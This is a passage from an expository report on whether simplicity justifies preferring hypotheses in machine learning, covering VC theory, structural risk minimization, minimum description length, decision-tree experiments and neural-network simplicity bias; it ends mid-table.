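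The reply works only if data and networks are simple in the same sense. The experiments measure simplicity by the size of a compressed network, the length of an arithmetic expression or the length of a repeating block, and none of these is Kolmogorov complexity. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that a standard transformer can do only a limited amount of computation for each input, which prevents it from carrying out many short algorithms that would generalize well. Transformers have failed at some problems that require applying the same step repeatedly, even though the rule behind such a problem may take only a few lines of code.

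## Justifying a preference for simplicity without assuming a simple world

Some people defend simplicity without making any claim about the data. In a 2025 paper and a 2026 sequel, Sterkenburg argues that anyone who wants a particular guarantee about predictions has to prefer simplicity, whether or not the truth is simple. He uses "simplicity" to mean the low capacity of a whole class of hypotheses.

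### What low capacity guarantees

Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis defined capacity precisely in 1971. A class of hypotheses *shatters* a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling those inputs, some hypothesis in the class gives exactly those labels. The *VC dimension* of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters.

In the earlier example of photographs arranged by brightness, the cutoff hypotheses can label any single photograph day or night. But they can't label the dimmer of two photographs day and the brighter one night, so their VC dimension is 1. If each hypothesis sets both a lower and an upper limit on the brightness of day photographs, the class can shatter two photographs. It can't shatter three, because no hypothesis can label only the middle one night, so its VC dimension is 2.

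A class of hypotheses has *uniform convergence* if a large enough random sample will very probably give every hypothesis in the class a training error close to its test error. The sample size needed may depend on the class, but not on the distribution the examples come from. Like the Occam bound, this holds for all the hypotheses at once.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that a hypothesis class has uniform convergence exactly when its VC dimension is finite. To see why it must be finite, suppose a class shatters 20,000 equally likely inputs and the learner sees 10,000 examples, which cover at most half of them. Some hypothesis in the class labels every input in the examples correctly and every other input incorrectly. Its training error is zero, but its test error is at least 50 percent. A class with infinite VC dimension shatters sets of any size, so this can happen however many examples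 the learner sees.

A finite VC dimension is enough because it limits how many patterns of labels the class can produce. For 10,000 photographs of different brightness, the cutoff hypotheses allow only 10,001 of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns. An argument like the one for the Occam bound can then count patterns instead of hypotheses, so it works even for infinite classes. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap for every hypothesis is at most

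c √((d + ln(1/δ)) / n)

where d is the VC dimension, n is the number of examples and c is a constant.

Sterkenburg argues from two premises that people should keep the hypothesis class simple. The first is that a learner gets this guarantee only by using a class of low capacity. The second is that people should want the guarantee, because the hypothesis with the lowest training error will then be nearly the best in the class, and its training error will be a good estimate of its error on new data. Neither premise requires the true rule to be simple.

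Like the guarantee for small sets of rules, this one is relative to the chosen class, which may contain no good hypothesis. In that case, the training error will at least be high. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos objected in 1999 that such theorems give "no guidance" about which small class to choose, and Sterkenburg agrees. People have to choose using what they know about the problem, and this usually favours larger classes, which rule out less. If small size were the only consideration, the argument would lead to a class with a single hypothesis, which has a VC dimension of 0 and leaves nothing to learn.

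### Simple classes and simple hypotheses

A class of complicated hypotheses can have low capacity. The 2¹⁰⁰ coin-toss rules described earlier, for example, have a VC dimension of at most 100, because shattering 101 inputs would take 2¹⁰¹ different hypotheses.

A class can also have infinite capacity even though each hypothesis in it looks simple. One such class labels a number x as 1 if sin(ax) is positive and as 0 otherwise, and its hypotheses differ only in the number a. If a is π, the inputs 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 all get the label 1. Adding 10π to a changes the label of 0.1 to 0, adding 100π changes the label of 0.01, and adding 1,000π changes the label of 0.001. These changes can be combined to produce any labeling of the three inputs, and the pattern continues for 0.0001 and beyond, so the class shatters sets of any size. Each label is stored in one digit of a/π. The capacity therefore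 doesn't show up in the number of parameters, but it does show up in description length, since writing a takes about as much space as writing the labels.

Parameter counts can mislead in practice too. Grünwald's *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* (2004) describes two laws that relate the intensity of a light to how bright it looks. Stevens' law is y = axᵇ and Fechner's is y = a ln(x + b), so each has two parameters. In Jae Myung, Vijay Balasubramanian and Mark Pitt (2000) generated many noisy samples of four points from Fechner's law. Stevens' law, though wrong, fitted 67 percent of the samples better because it can fit more patterns.

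Vapnik called Occam's razor "misleading" in 1998 because he took it to recommend using few parameters. The philosophers Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni likewise see capacity as an alternative to simplicity. Sterkenburg keeps the word "simplicity" because a class that allows fewer patterns is simpler in a natural sense, and because capacity, unlike description length, stays the same when someone rewrites the hypotheses in another language. The disagreement is mostly about words, since Sterkenburg accepts the critics' main point about small sets of complicated rules.

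### Trading fit for simplicity

Modern learners often use classes with enormous capacity, so the advice to keep the class simple has become hard to follow. Sterkenburg therefore extends the argument to *regularization*, which means accepting a worse fit in exchange for simplicity. He focuses on *structural risk minimization*, a method that Vapnik and Chervonenkis published in 1974. Before seeing the data, someone divides a large class into a sequence of smaller ones with finite capacity, such as polynomials of degree 1, degree 2 and so on. The learner then picks the hypothesis h with the lowest value of

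training error of h + c √((d_k + ln(1/w_k) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

The terms have these meanings:

- d_k is the VC dimension of class k, which contains h. If several classes contain h, the learner uses the one with the smallest penalty.
- w_k is the weight of class k. The weights sum to at most one, and a lower weight means a larger penalty.
- δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails.
- n is the number of training examples, and c is a constant as before.

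The sum is an upper limit on the test error of h, so the learner picks the hypothesis with the lowest limit. If every class contains only one hypothesis, the capacities are all equal and only the weights matter, as in the Occam bound.

For example, suppose there are 10,000 examples and 100 equally weighted classes, each containing the one before, with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. If δ is 0.05 and, for illustration, c is 1, the penalty is 2.9 percentage points for class 1 and 7.6 for class 50. If the best hypothesis in class 1 gets 12 percent of the training examples wrong and the best in class 50 gets 8 percent wrong, training error plus penalty comes to 14.9 for the first and 15.6 for the second, so the learner picks the one from class 1. The preference for simplicity weakens as data accumulate. With 100,000 examples and the same training errors, the totals are 12.9 and 10.4, so the learner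 picks the one from class 50.

### If the order of the classes is wrong

Falco Bargagli Stoffi, Gustavo Cevolani and Giorgio Gnecco (2022), in *Simple Models in Complex Worlds*, tested whether this preference helps in general. As Sterkenburg recounts, they took a low-capacity and a high-capacity class with no hypotheses in common. They compared structural risk minimization with a learner that picks the hypothesis with the lowest training error from both classes. The true rule belongs to the low-capacity class in a "simple world" and to the high-capacity class in a "complex world". They calculated how many examples would guarantee that each learner chose from the correct class. Structural risk minimization needed fewer examples than the other learner in the simple world and more in the complex one, so they concluded that regularization can either help or hinder learning.

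These numbers are upper limits, so they don't prove that the method learns more slowly in a complex world. But Sterkenburg accepts that the guarantees are better when the chosen order suits the problem. He replies with an idea that Grünwald calls *luckiness*. In *Lucky Ockham*, a 2012 talk, Grünwald recommends favouring a small part of a large class because this helps a lot if the small part contains a good hypothesis and does little harm if it doesn't. People can follow this advice without believing that the small part probably contains a good hypothesis.

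In the example with 100 classes, a learner that searches them all together has the same limit on the gap for every hypothesis:

| First class that contains the hypothesis | Limit, all classes together | Limit, structural risk minimization |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 points | 2.9 points |
| 25 | 10.1 points | 5.7 points |
| 50 | 10.1 points | 7.6 points |
| 100 | 10.1 points | 10.4 points |

The limit improves for 95 of the 100 classes, and it gets worse by at most about 0.2 points for the other five.

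This helps little if someone is unlucky and already considered 10.1 points too weak. Sterkenburg answers that people can tell from the learner's choice how lucky it was. If it picks a hypothesis with a low training error from an early class, the test error is probably low too. A high training error, or a choice from a very late class, suggests that the sequence didn't suit the problem. People can then design another sequence, but they need fresh data to keep the guarantee.

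A more serious difficulty is that such guarantees may not require trading fit for simplicity. Sterkenburg proves that a learner that only minimizes training error can't get them for a class with infinite capacity. But he concedes that he has no theorem ruling out every other method that avoids the trade, and he suggests that cross-validation may be an exception.

In the earlier case of cross-validation, with 1,000 learners and 5,000 held-back examples, every test result is very probably within a few points of the true error, however high the capacity of the class that the learner searched. So people can measure how good a hypothesis is without penalizing capacity. But the held-back examples don't guarantee, as low capacity does, that each learner found nearly the best hypothesis in its class. Sterkenburg's argument is therefore a stronger reason to expect a good search than to trust the result.

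### A strategy for limited data

*Minimum description length* (MDL), an approach to learning that Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, treats the shortest description of a dataset as the best explanation of it (Grünwald and Roos, *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, 2019). Webb and Domingos criticized MDL for assuming that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true, and Webb asked why simple models would be useful in a complex world.

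Grünwald replies in his tutorial that preferring simple models when data are scarce, as MDL does, is a strategy rather than a claim about how the world works. He writes that a strategy "cannot be true or false, it is 'clever' or 'stupid'". He also answers the objection that description length is arbitrary. Newer versions of MDL assign a code to a whole class of hypotheses, and the class's complexity depends on how well it can fit random data, not on how anyone writes the hypotheses.

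His main example is a curve that no polynomial matches exactly, y = eˣ for x between −1 and 1. Suppose the measurements of y include random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. Replacing the best straight line with the best quadratic reduces the average squared error by about 0.026, and a cubic reduces it by only another 0.0007. But each extra coefficient lets the fitted curve follow the noise, which adds about 0.3²/n to the error, where n is the number of examples. With 20 examples this is 0.0045, so the quadratic is worth using and the cubic isn't. With 2,000 examples it is 0.000045, so the cubic is worth using too.

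The error from fitting noise depends on the number of coefficients and not on the true curve, so this part of the argument holds even in a complicated world. But the quadratic predicts well only if it comes close to the true curve. If the true curve were sin(100x), a quadratic would still fit less of the noise than a degree-15 polynomial, but it would miss almost all of the curve's variation. Grünwald's argument shows that simple models reduce one kind of error, which can make them the best option when there is little data, but it doesn't guarantee that they will predict well.

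### Fewer changes of mind

Kevin Kelly's defence of Occam's razor, which Shalizi prefers, is about finding the true theory rather than predicting well. Suppose a machine will release a finite number of marbles at unpredictable times, and someone wants to know the total. The simplest answer is always the number that have appeared so far. A person who gives this answer changes it once for each marble.

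Suppose another person also starts that way but says "three" after seeing only two marbles. If no third marble comes, she must eventually go back to two, or she will never reach the truth if there are only two. The third marble might then arrive, and she would have to return to three. Her answers would be zero, one, three, two and three, which is four changes. In the worst case, anyone who answers with more marbles than they have seen changes their mind more often than necessary.

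This argument doesn't assume that small numbers are more likely, and it gives no reason to believe, after two marbles, that there won't be a third. If the third marble had come promptly, the person who jumped ahead to "three" would have changed their answer one time fewer, so waiting has an advantage only in the worst case. The argument also depends on a new marble being able to refute "two" when no amount of waiting can refute "three". Kelly's argument works for questions with this structure, but it doesn't show that a simple hypothesis will have a low test error.

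### Norton's background facts

In *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), the philosopher John Norton accepts that it is sensible to investigate simple hypotheses first, even if nature doesn't favour them. They are easier to work with, and new data usually refute them sooner if they are wrong. But he denies that simplicity is ever a sign of truth in itself. He argues that successful appeals to simplicity stand in for unstated facts about the subject.

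Norton imagines someone who finds a single track of bird footprints on a beach. The simplest explanation is one bird, and nobody considers a pair of one-legged birds hopping in step. Farther along, many tracks criss-cross the sand. Most people would conclude that a flock made them, even though one very busy bird would again be the simplest explanation. In both cases, people rely on what they know about birds.

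He makes the same argument about fitting curves. In his example, the true relation is the straight line y = x, and the data cover values of x from 0 to 0.9. If someone records z = sin⁻¹(x) instead of x, the true relation becomes y = sin(z), which isn't a polynomial. Polynomials in z up to degree 4 still fit well within the range of the data, but they become inaccurate just beyond it. A preference for low-degree polynomials therefore leads to the true relation only if someone has chosen a suitable scale.

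This objection is strong against treating the simplest curve as the true one, but weaker against Sterkenburg, whose guarantee covers only new examples from the same process as the training data. Norton's polynomials predict well within the original range. Sterkenburg finds Norton's view too coarse because structural risk minimization has its guarantees whether or not the truth belongs to an early class. He agrees that the guarantees are stronger if the truth is in an early class, and that the theory can't provide the right sequence of classes.

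In *Simplicity in Model Selection*, another chapter of the same book, Norton examines the Akaike Information Criterion, a popular formula that scores a model by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the data, minus one for each adjustable parameter. For 100 coin tosses, it favors treating the coin as fair if 43 to 57 land heads, and otherwise favors estimating the coin's bias from the data. Norton points out that the penalty comes from asking which estimates would do best on average over all the datasets the coin might produce, and from assuming that the true hypothesis belongs to the model, so it doesn't require assuming that nature is simple.

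He also shows how to get a better score from the formula without improving the fit. Someone can fit a model with two parameters, fix the second at its best value, and present the result as a model with one parameter. It fits equally well, but its penalty is one point smaller. Structural risk minimization rules out this trick because its guarantee holds only for classes chosen before anyone sees the data. Sterkenburg gives the same answer to a similar puzzle that Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober raised in 1994. The guarantee also doesn't require the class to contain the truth, whereas Akaike's derivation, as Norton presents it, does. The guarantee still requires independent examples from an unchanging process, which is a background fact of the kind Norton has in mind.

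### Decisions with missing data

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) acknowledge that Sterkenburg's argument doesn't assume that the truth is simple. They accept that simplicity can matter when algorithms need different amounts of computation. But they call simplicity's broader relevance to decisions "obscure", partly because people disagree about what "simple" means. They also question why anyone should choose a single hypothesis instead of considering all the plausible ones that fit the evidence.

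They are mainly concerned with problems that don't shrink as datasets grow. Suppose half the people contacted for an election poll respond, and 60 percent of those favour a certain candidate. Support among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 30 to 80 percent, depending on what the others think. At a response rate of 2 percent, which is higher than many recent American polls achieve, the range is about 1 to 99 percent. A larger poll with the same response rate doesn't narrow these ranges. Narrowing them requires a different kind of data, or an assumption about the people who didn't respond. The simplest assumption is that they resemble those who did, but theorems about capacity give no reason to believe it.

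Medical decisions raise a similar problem because nobody can observe how a patient who received one treatment would have responded to another. Kelly adds that acting on a prediction can change the process that produced the data. Sterkenburg accepts Kelly's point as a limit on the whole theory, which covers only passive prediction of new examples from the same source. His argument is stronger for a task like labelling photographs of animals, where the training photographs can be drawn at random from the same source as the new ones and the labels don't depend on what anyone does with the predictions.

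## Whether simpler decision trees predict better

In the 1990s, researchers tested the Occam thesis directly on decision trees. Trees suit this because their simplicity is easy to measure by counting the tests they contain, and thousands of different trees often fit the same training data.

A program such as Quinlan's C4.5 grows a decision tree from the top. It picks the test that best separates the labels, such as whether a patient is over 55, and divides the training examples by the result. It repeats this within each group until all the examples in the group have the same label or no test separates them any further. Each final group is a *leaf*, which gives one label to every input that reaches it. Some leaves may hold only one or two examples, so their labels can reflect accidents of the sample. *Pruning* replaces a branch with a single leaf, and C4.5 does this when it estimates that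 the change won't raise the error rate on new examples.

Comparing pruned and unpruned trees isn't a fair test of the Occam thesis, because pruning usually worsens the fit to the training data. In Schaffer's experiments, pruning helped on some problems and hurt on others, but Webb points out that a defender of the thesis can say simplicity did help and the loss of fit sometimes cancelled the gain. A better test avoids this problem by comparing trees that fit the training data equally well.

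### Building every tree that fits

In *Exploring the Decision Forest*, Murphy and Pazzani (1994) used a massively parallel computer to build every tree that fitted a training set perfectly. In their main task, an input has five yes-or-no features, X, Y, Z, A and B. The right answer is yes if X, Y and Z are all true, or if A and B are both true. There are 32 possible inputs, and a tree needs at least 8 tests to get them all right. In each of 100 trials, they built trees from 20 randomly chosen inputs and checked them on the other 12. On average, 377 trees with 8 tests fitted the training data, but only about 18 of these also got the other 12 inputs right.

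Average error rose with tree size from 7 tests to 16, as the Occam thesis predicts. This pattern did not hold among smaller trees, where trees with 5 tests made fewer errors on average than trees with 4, and trees with 7 made fewer than trees with 6.

This is partly because the sizes come from different trials. A tree with 4 tests can fit only if the 20 examples happen to leave out much of the pattern, and trees of every size predict less accurately when fitted to such examples. Murphy and Pazzani therefore grouped the trials by the size of the smallest tree that fitted. In the groups where that tree had 4 or 6 tests, the smallest trees were still not the most accurate on average. The dip at 5 tests also remained when they excluded the 31 trials with the least representative training sets.

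They then trained on 31 of the 32 inputs, which made the result more extreme. No tree with fewer than 8 tests is correct on all 32 inputs, so any tree that small that fits the 31 must be wrong about the last one.

The results on other tasks varied:

| Task | Tests in the smallest correct tree | Average accuracy of trees that fit |
|---|---|---|
| A is true | 1 | Smallest trees best |
| A and B are true | 2 | Smallest trees best |
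| X, Y and Z, or A and B | 8 | 5 tests better than 4, and 7 better than 6 |
| Multiplexer | 7 | 5 tests better than 4, by about 4 percent |
| Choosing contact lenses | 6 | Smallest trees not always best |
| Landing a space shuttle | 7 | Accuracy fell as size rose, over the sizes tested |

In the multiplexer task, two of the features determine which of four others gives the answer, and two more features are irrelevant.

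These averages count against the razor, but Murphy and Pazzani also ran a comparison that favours it. In 1,000 further trials of the main task, they compared pairs of trees of different sizes that fitted the same training set. The smaller tree was more often the more accurate one, and its advantage mostly grew with the difference in size. This is close to what the Occam thesis claims. The smallest tree was also a better choice than a random tree of any given larger size, except in some very rare extreme cases.

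There was an exception that a learner could use in the 211 of 1,000 trials where the smallest tree that fitted had 6 tests. In those trials, a random tree with 8 tests was more accurate than the smallest tree 56 percent of the time and equally accurate another 21 percent. But someone would have to know a good deal about the task to know when to choose the larger tree. Knowing the size of the correct tree isn't enough, because when the smallest tree had 5 tests, it was more likely to be the more accurate choice than a tree with 8.

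Murphy and Pazzani concluded that people who know nothing about a task should still prefer simpler trees, and that Occam's razor may be a statement about which tasks people are likely to meet. According to Webb's summary of a 1995 follow-up report, Murphy found that a preference for small or complex trees did well when it matched the complexity of the classifier that best described the true rule. The critics' account predicts this result, since how well a fixed preference matches the true rule depends on the rule.

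Murphy also found that the simplest trees did better than the average tree when the data included either irrelevant attributes or unnecessary attributes that were strongly correlated with the answer. Irrelevant attributes probably matter because they create many more ways to build a large tree that fits by luck. If so, the advantage of small trees on such data doesn't depend entirely on how simple the true rule is.

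In 1993, the computer scientist Robert Holte reported that rules testing a single attribute came within a few percentage points of the accuracy of complex trees on many standard real-world datasets. This is evidence that the datasets were simple, but as Webb notes, the simple rules never beat the complex trees.

### Adding branches where there are no examples

Webb made pairs of trees that gave the same answer for every training example but differed in size. To make the larger tree in each pair, he added branches to a finished tree, only in regions that no training example reached.

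His illustration has ten training examples with two numerical attributes, A and B. The three positive examples have low values of both. All seven negative examples have A above 5, and five of them also have B above 5. C4.5 can separate the labels with one test, whether A is at most 5, so it stops there. The tree then labels every new example with a low A and a high B as positive, although the training data include no such examples.

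Webb objects that nothing in the data supports this label. He relies instead on the *similarity assumption*, that objects which are alike probably belong to the same class. A new example with a low A and a high B resembles the three positives in one respect and the five negatives in another. To compare the evidence, he uses the score

(P + 1) / (T + 2)

where T is the number of training examples that are similar in some respect and P is the number of those with a given label. Three positives out of three score 4/5, or 0.80, and five negatives out of five score 6/7, or about 0.86. The evidence for a negative label is slightly stronger, so his program adds a second test and labels the empty region negative.

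The program, C4.5X, searches each leaf of a tree in turn for a region that contains no training examples but where examples from elsewhere in the tree support a different label more strongly. It adds at most one test per leaf and considers only numerical attributes. Every new test divides inputs that could occur, so the added complexity isn't just a longer way of writing the same rule.

Webb tried this on 13 public datasets, most of them medical. He split each at random 100 times, with 80 percent for training and 20 percent for testing. The number of nodes (tests and leaves together) typically grew by about half. These are some of the results for unpruned trees:

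| Dataset | Nodes before | Nodes after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease (Cleveland) | 66.7 | 100.2 | 72.8% | 74.4% |
| Types of glass | 43.0 | 69.7 | 74.0% | 75.3% |
| Diabetes | 164.8 | 238.8 | 70.2% | 71.3% |
| Iris flowers | 9.0 | 16.0 | 95.4% | 95.7% |
| Underactive thyroid | 29.4 | 47.5 | 99.51% | 99.46% |

Testing 13 datasets with and without pruning gave 26 comparisons. Accuracy rose significantly in 15 and fell significantly in 2, both on the thyroid data. The largest gain was 1.6 percentage points, on the heart disease data. On average, accuracy rose by about 0.7 points for unpruned trees and 0.4 points for pruned ones.

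To find out why the thyroid data were different, Webb added two datasets with the same patients and attributes but different labels. Accuracy rose very slightly on one of the three datasets, fell very slightly on another, and changed too little on the third to tell the direction. He left the question open.

The evidence is probably weaker than the significance tests suggest. The 100 splits of each dataset reuse the same examples, so they aren't independent, and three of the 13 datasets describe the same patients. But average accuracy rose on 12 of the 13 datasets, both with and without pruning, which would be unlikely if the extra branches had no effect.

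So a tree can become both more complicated and more accurate without fitting its training data any better. This refutes the idea that added complexity is justified only by a better fit. It is weaker evidence against the Occam thesis as Webb worded it, which is about what usually happens. He compared trees with versions he had changed in a way he had good reason to think would help, rather than comparing random pairs. Most other ways of adding branches to empty regions would presumably do harm.

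Webb writes that his results don't support complexity for its own sake or count against pruning. On 8 of the 13 datasets, adding branches to a pruned tree gave better predictions than adding them to an unpruned one.

Webb was attacking only the view that shorter classifiers predict better. A defender could also reply that the similarity assumption is itself a preference for simplicity, since it resembles Belkin's preference for smooth functions. But "simple" would then no longer mean "short", so this reply wouldn't defend the view Webb attacked.

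### Domingos's two razors

Domingos thought people were arguing about different claims because the razor has two meanings. In *Occam's Two Razors*, Domingos (1998) accepts the first, which treats simplicity as a goal in itself. If two models will be equally accurate on new data, people should choose the simpler one, mainly because it is easier to understand. The second is essentially the Occam thesis, applied to any two models with the same training error. Domingos argues that it is false as a universal principle and unreliable as a rule of thumb.

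He presented the paper at a data mining conference in New York. According to an attendee's blog post, Abbott Analytics' *In Praise of Simpler Models* (2006), the talk caused an uproar and some of the audience were yelling.

Some of his best evidence came from *ensembles*, which combine the predictions of many models. In *bagging*, a program draws many random samples from the training data, grows a tree from each, and takes a majority vote of their predictions. If 25 trees each got 30 percent of new examples wrong and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be wrong less than 2 percent of the time. Trees grown from the same data tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain is much smaller. But the ensemble still usually predicts better than a single tree, even though it is far more complicated than any tree in it.

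*Boosting* is a closer test of the second razor. It grows trees in sequence and gives more weight to the examples that earlier trees got wrong. In 1997, Robert Schapire and colleagues reported using it to recognize printed letters. Five boosted trees fitted the training data perfectly and had a test error of 8.4 percent. A far more complex model with 1,000 trees fitted the training data equally well, but its test error was only 3.1 percent.

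In a 1997 experiment, Domingos trained single sets of rules to imitate ensembles, using a large number of artificial examples that the ensembles had labeled. Across 26 datasets, these rules were more accurate than rules learned directly from the original data, keeping about 60 percent of the ensemble's gain, but they were typically two to six times as complex. They might be shorter in a different language from the one the learner used.

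Webb's extra branches, like bagging, seem to work by reducing variance, the part of the error that comes from sensitivity to the particular training sample. In 1996, he thought they increased variance slightly but reduced systematic errors by more. His later analysis gave the opposite result, and on a web page about the technique, which he named *grafting*, Webb now describes its effect as "bagging-like variance reduction". Adding branches can reduce variance, which is awkward for the usual argument for small trees, that they have less of it.

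In 1999, Webb published a version of grafting that uses, for each leaf, only the training examples that fail at most one test on the way to it. It kept the improvement in accuracy but produced much simpler trees than the first version did. Much of the complexity that the first version added was therefore unnecessary, and the improvement came from the extra evidence behind some of the labels.

### Counting the hypotheses a learner tries

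Domingos argues that complicated models often do badly because they usually result from longer searches, rather than because complexity itself causes overfitting.

Suppose 50 examples have coin-toss labels. A rule chosen in advance will get about 25 right. If a learner tries 1,000 unrelated rules and keeps the best, that rule will typically get about 36 right, or 72 percent, but it will still get only half of new examples right. The length of the rules makes no difference. But there are far more long rules than short ones, so a learner that considers long rules usually tries more rules, and people then mistake the effect of trying more rules for an effect of length.

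Quinlan and Mike Cameron-Jones had already reported in 1995 that a more extensive search for rules often led to worse predictions.

Domingos, in *Beyond Occam's Razor* (2000), estimates a hypothesis's error from the search steps that led to it. Both versions of this method that he tried made a rule learner significantly more accurate. He acknowledges that the method seems paradoxical, because the same hypothesis has a different expected error depending on how a learner found it. The paradox goes away if expected error depends on what the person judging the hypothesis knows. A rule that fits 36 of 50 examples has only one true error rate, but someone who knows it was the best of 1,000 rules has less reason to trust it than someone who knows it was the first one tried.

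This is similar to the critics' point about small sets. The Occam bound depends on how many hypotheses the learner could have chosen, whereas Domingos counts only those it tried, which are often far fewer. The number of tries can't be the whole explanation, because a learner that copies the training labels into a table tries only one hypothesis and fits the data perfectly, yet learns nothing about new examples. Domingos's account works best for learners that first propose a hypothesis and then check it against the data.

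Zahálka and Zelezný (2011), in *An Experimental Test of Occam's Razor in Classification*, tested Domingos's account with polynomial classifiers on 30 public datasets. Their results supported it at the 5 percent significance level. But they found it hard to separate a model's complexity from the number of models tested, which makes the result less decisive.

### Measuring trees in bits

Needham and Dowe (2001), in *Message Length as an Effective Ockham's Razor in Decision Tree Induction*, object that the experiments against the razor judged a tree's simplicity by its number of nodes. They instead used *message length*, the total description length of the tree and the training labels, and found that shorter messages went with better predictions.

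The two measures can give different results for trees of the same size. Suppose two trees with two tests each perfectly fit 100 training examples, 60 labelled yes and 40 labelled no. Each tree has one leaf for all the yes examples and two for the no examples. The first tree splits the no examples 39 to 1 between its two leaves, and the second splits them 20 to 20. A common code takes log₂(n + 1) bits for the labels in a leaf whose n examples all have the same label. The no labels then take 6.3 bits with the first tree and 8.8 with the second, so the first has the shorter message if the tests take equally long to describe.

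Tests also differ in how many bits they take to encode. A Monash University page, *Decision Trees / Classification Trees*, explains that naming one of three attributes takes log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.6. The next test down the same branch takes 1 bit, because only two attributes are left, and the one after that takes none. With 1,000 attributes to choose from, naming one takes about 10 bits. A test therefore adds more to the message length when the learner had more alternatives, which partly addresses Domingos's concern about long searches.

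Description length can also be useful in practice. In *MDL-based Decision Tree Pruning*, Mehta, Rissanen and Agrawal (1995) compared it with three other ways of choosing which branches to prune and found that it produced small trees with good accuracy.

This is a reasonable reply to experiments like Murphy and Pazzani's, but not to Webb's. No training example reaches the region he relabels, so the extra test lengthens the description of the tree without shortening the description of the labels. Webb pointed out in 1996 that description-length methods, at least with their usual priors, would never add a branch on this kind of evidence, yet his trees predicted better with such branches.

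### Sampling trees on real data

Murphy and Pazzani could build every tree only because their tasks were tiny. The number of possible trees grows roughly as dᶜ, where d is the number of available tests and c is the number each tree uses. If d and c are both 20, there are about 10²⁶ possible trees.

In *Occam's Razor Just Got Sharper* (2007), Esmeir and Markovitch used several methods to sample decision trees that fit the training data. They did this on many real datasets and compared each tree's size with its accuracy. Smaller trees tended to be more accurate, and the correlation was statistically significant on most of the datasets.

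This is the best evidence in favour of the Occam thesis for trees, because it covers ordinary data and doesn't depend on how one program builds trees. It is compatible with Webb's result. Most large trees that fit a dataset have extra branches that the data don't support, so they predict worse on average, while Webb's are large because he added branches that other examples supported.

The correlation also doesn't show that small size causes better predictions. If a tree sorts 200 training examples into 10 leaves, each leaf's label rests on 20 examples on average, but with 50 leaves it rests on only 4. Webb's score is 21/22, or about 0.95, for 20 examples that all agree, and 5/6, or about 0.83, for 4. Small trees may predict better because each leaf has more evidence behind it. Grafting would then help for the same reason, since it uses examples from elsewhere in the tree to label regions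 that have none of their own.

### Simplicity as a stand-in for something else

In *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (2025), Marina Dubova and 14 co-authors, including Grünwald, treat simplicity in general as a proxy for qualities that people actually want. They consider how well it works as a proxy for accuracy, ease of understanding and several other goals.

Dubova and colleagues distinguish two kinds of simplicity. A model is simple *by components* if it has few meaningful parts, such as causes or variables. It is simple *by constraints* if it could fit only a few of the patterns that the data might have shown, which is close to what this report calls low capacity. The two often go together, because a part that can adjust to the data lets a model fit more patterns. But a model with many parts that can't adjust can be simple by constraints without being simple by components. Their example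 is quantum electrodynamics, the physical theory of light and matter, which has many components but makes extremely precise predictions.

Grafting also adds nodes to a tree without adding capacity. A grafted tree gives the same answers as the original on every training example, whatever the labels are, so C4.5X can't fit random labels any better than C4.5 can. Webb's experiment is therefore a counterexample to the claim that trees with fewer nodes predict better, but not to the arguments about capacity.

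Dubova and colleagues conclude that simplicity by constraints improves accuracy when the simplifying assumptions are reliable and reduces it when they are wrong, and that some very complex models are surprisingly insensitive to noise. The tree experiments fit this description fairly well. They contradict both the claim that the simpler tree is always better and the claim that extra nodes are harmful in themselves. A weaker claim, that the smaller of two equally well-fitting trees usually predicts better, has held on most of the real datasets where anyone has checked it.

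## What happens when a neural network's bias does not match its data

Researchers mostly compared finished decision trees, but with neural networks they can change the bias itself. They can build networks that favour simple rules strongly, weakly or hardly at all, and train them on the same data. They can also keep the network the same and change the data. Both kinds of experiment give better evidence about causes than a correlation does.

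### Weakening the simplicity bias

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (*Nature Communications*, 2025), Mingard and colleagues used the 128 strings of seven zeros and ones described earlier. Their network had ten layers of 40 units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through an *activation function*, in this case tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1.

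To estimate the network's prior, they drew all its weights at random 100 million times and recorded which rule the untrained network computed each time. A rule that came up in a million draws had a prior probability of about 1 percent. They then scored each rule's complexity with a version of Lempel-Ziv compression, which scans the rule's list of 128 answers and collects the distinct patterns needed to rebuild it. The score is 7 times the number of patterns, averaged over reading the list forwards and backwards. A list of all zeros scores 7, and the highest score they observed was 179.

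The strength of the bias depends on how widely the random weights vary. With a standard deviation of 1, simple rules came up far more often than complex ones. The probabilities roughly followed Zipf's law, with the most common rule coming up about 1 time in 89, the second half as often, the third a third as often, and so on. With a standard deviation of 8, each layer magnifies small differences between inputs, so similar strings get unrelated answers and the bias weakens. If the size of the weights and the number and width of the layers all grew without limit, all rules would become equally probable.

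Mingard and colleagues trained both networks on 64 strings until they got every one right, tested them on the other 64, and repeated this from 1,000 random starting points for each true rule. Since the networks always fit the training strings perfectly, any difference in test error came from which of the fitting rules they learned. The weakly biased network made many more test errors than the strongly biased one when the true rule was simple, and both did poorly when it was very complex.

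The two networks also made different kinds of mistakes. The strongly biased network usually learned a rule simpler than the true one, and the weakly biased network usually learned one more complex.

### How strong the bias has to be

Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the weakly biased network's prior made the simplest rules about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average rule. The network learned complex rules anyway because there are so many of them. Each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of rules.

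An idealized calculation shows how strong a bias toward simplicity must be to offset the larger number of complex rules. Suppose there are 2ᴷ rules of K bits, for every K up to 128, and each has a weight proportional to 2^(−aK). If a is 1, each extra bit doubles the number of rules but halves the weight of each, so every level of complexity has the same total weight. If a is less than 1, the total weight grows with complexity, so complex rules together outweigh simple ones.

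A rule unrelated to the true one has a chance of 2⁻⁶⁴ of fitting 64 labels by luck, so all the lucky rules together have a weight of about 2⁻⁶⁴. The true rule is likely to win only if its own weight is greater than that. If we ignore rules that partly agree with the true one, the odds are:

| a | Weight lost with each extra bit | True rule of 20 bits | True rule of 50 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 140 billion to 1 in favour | 127 to 1 in favour |
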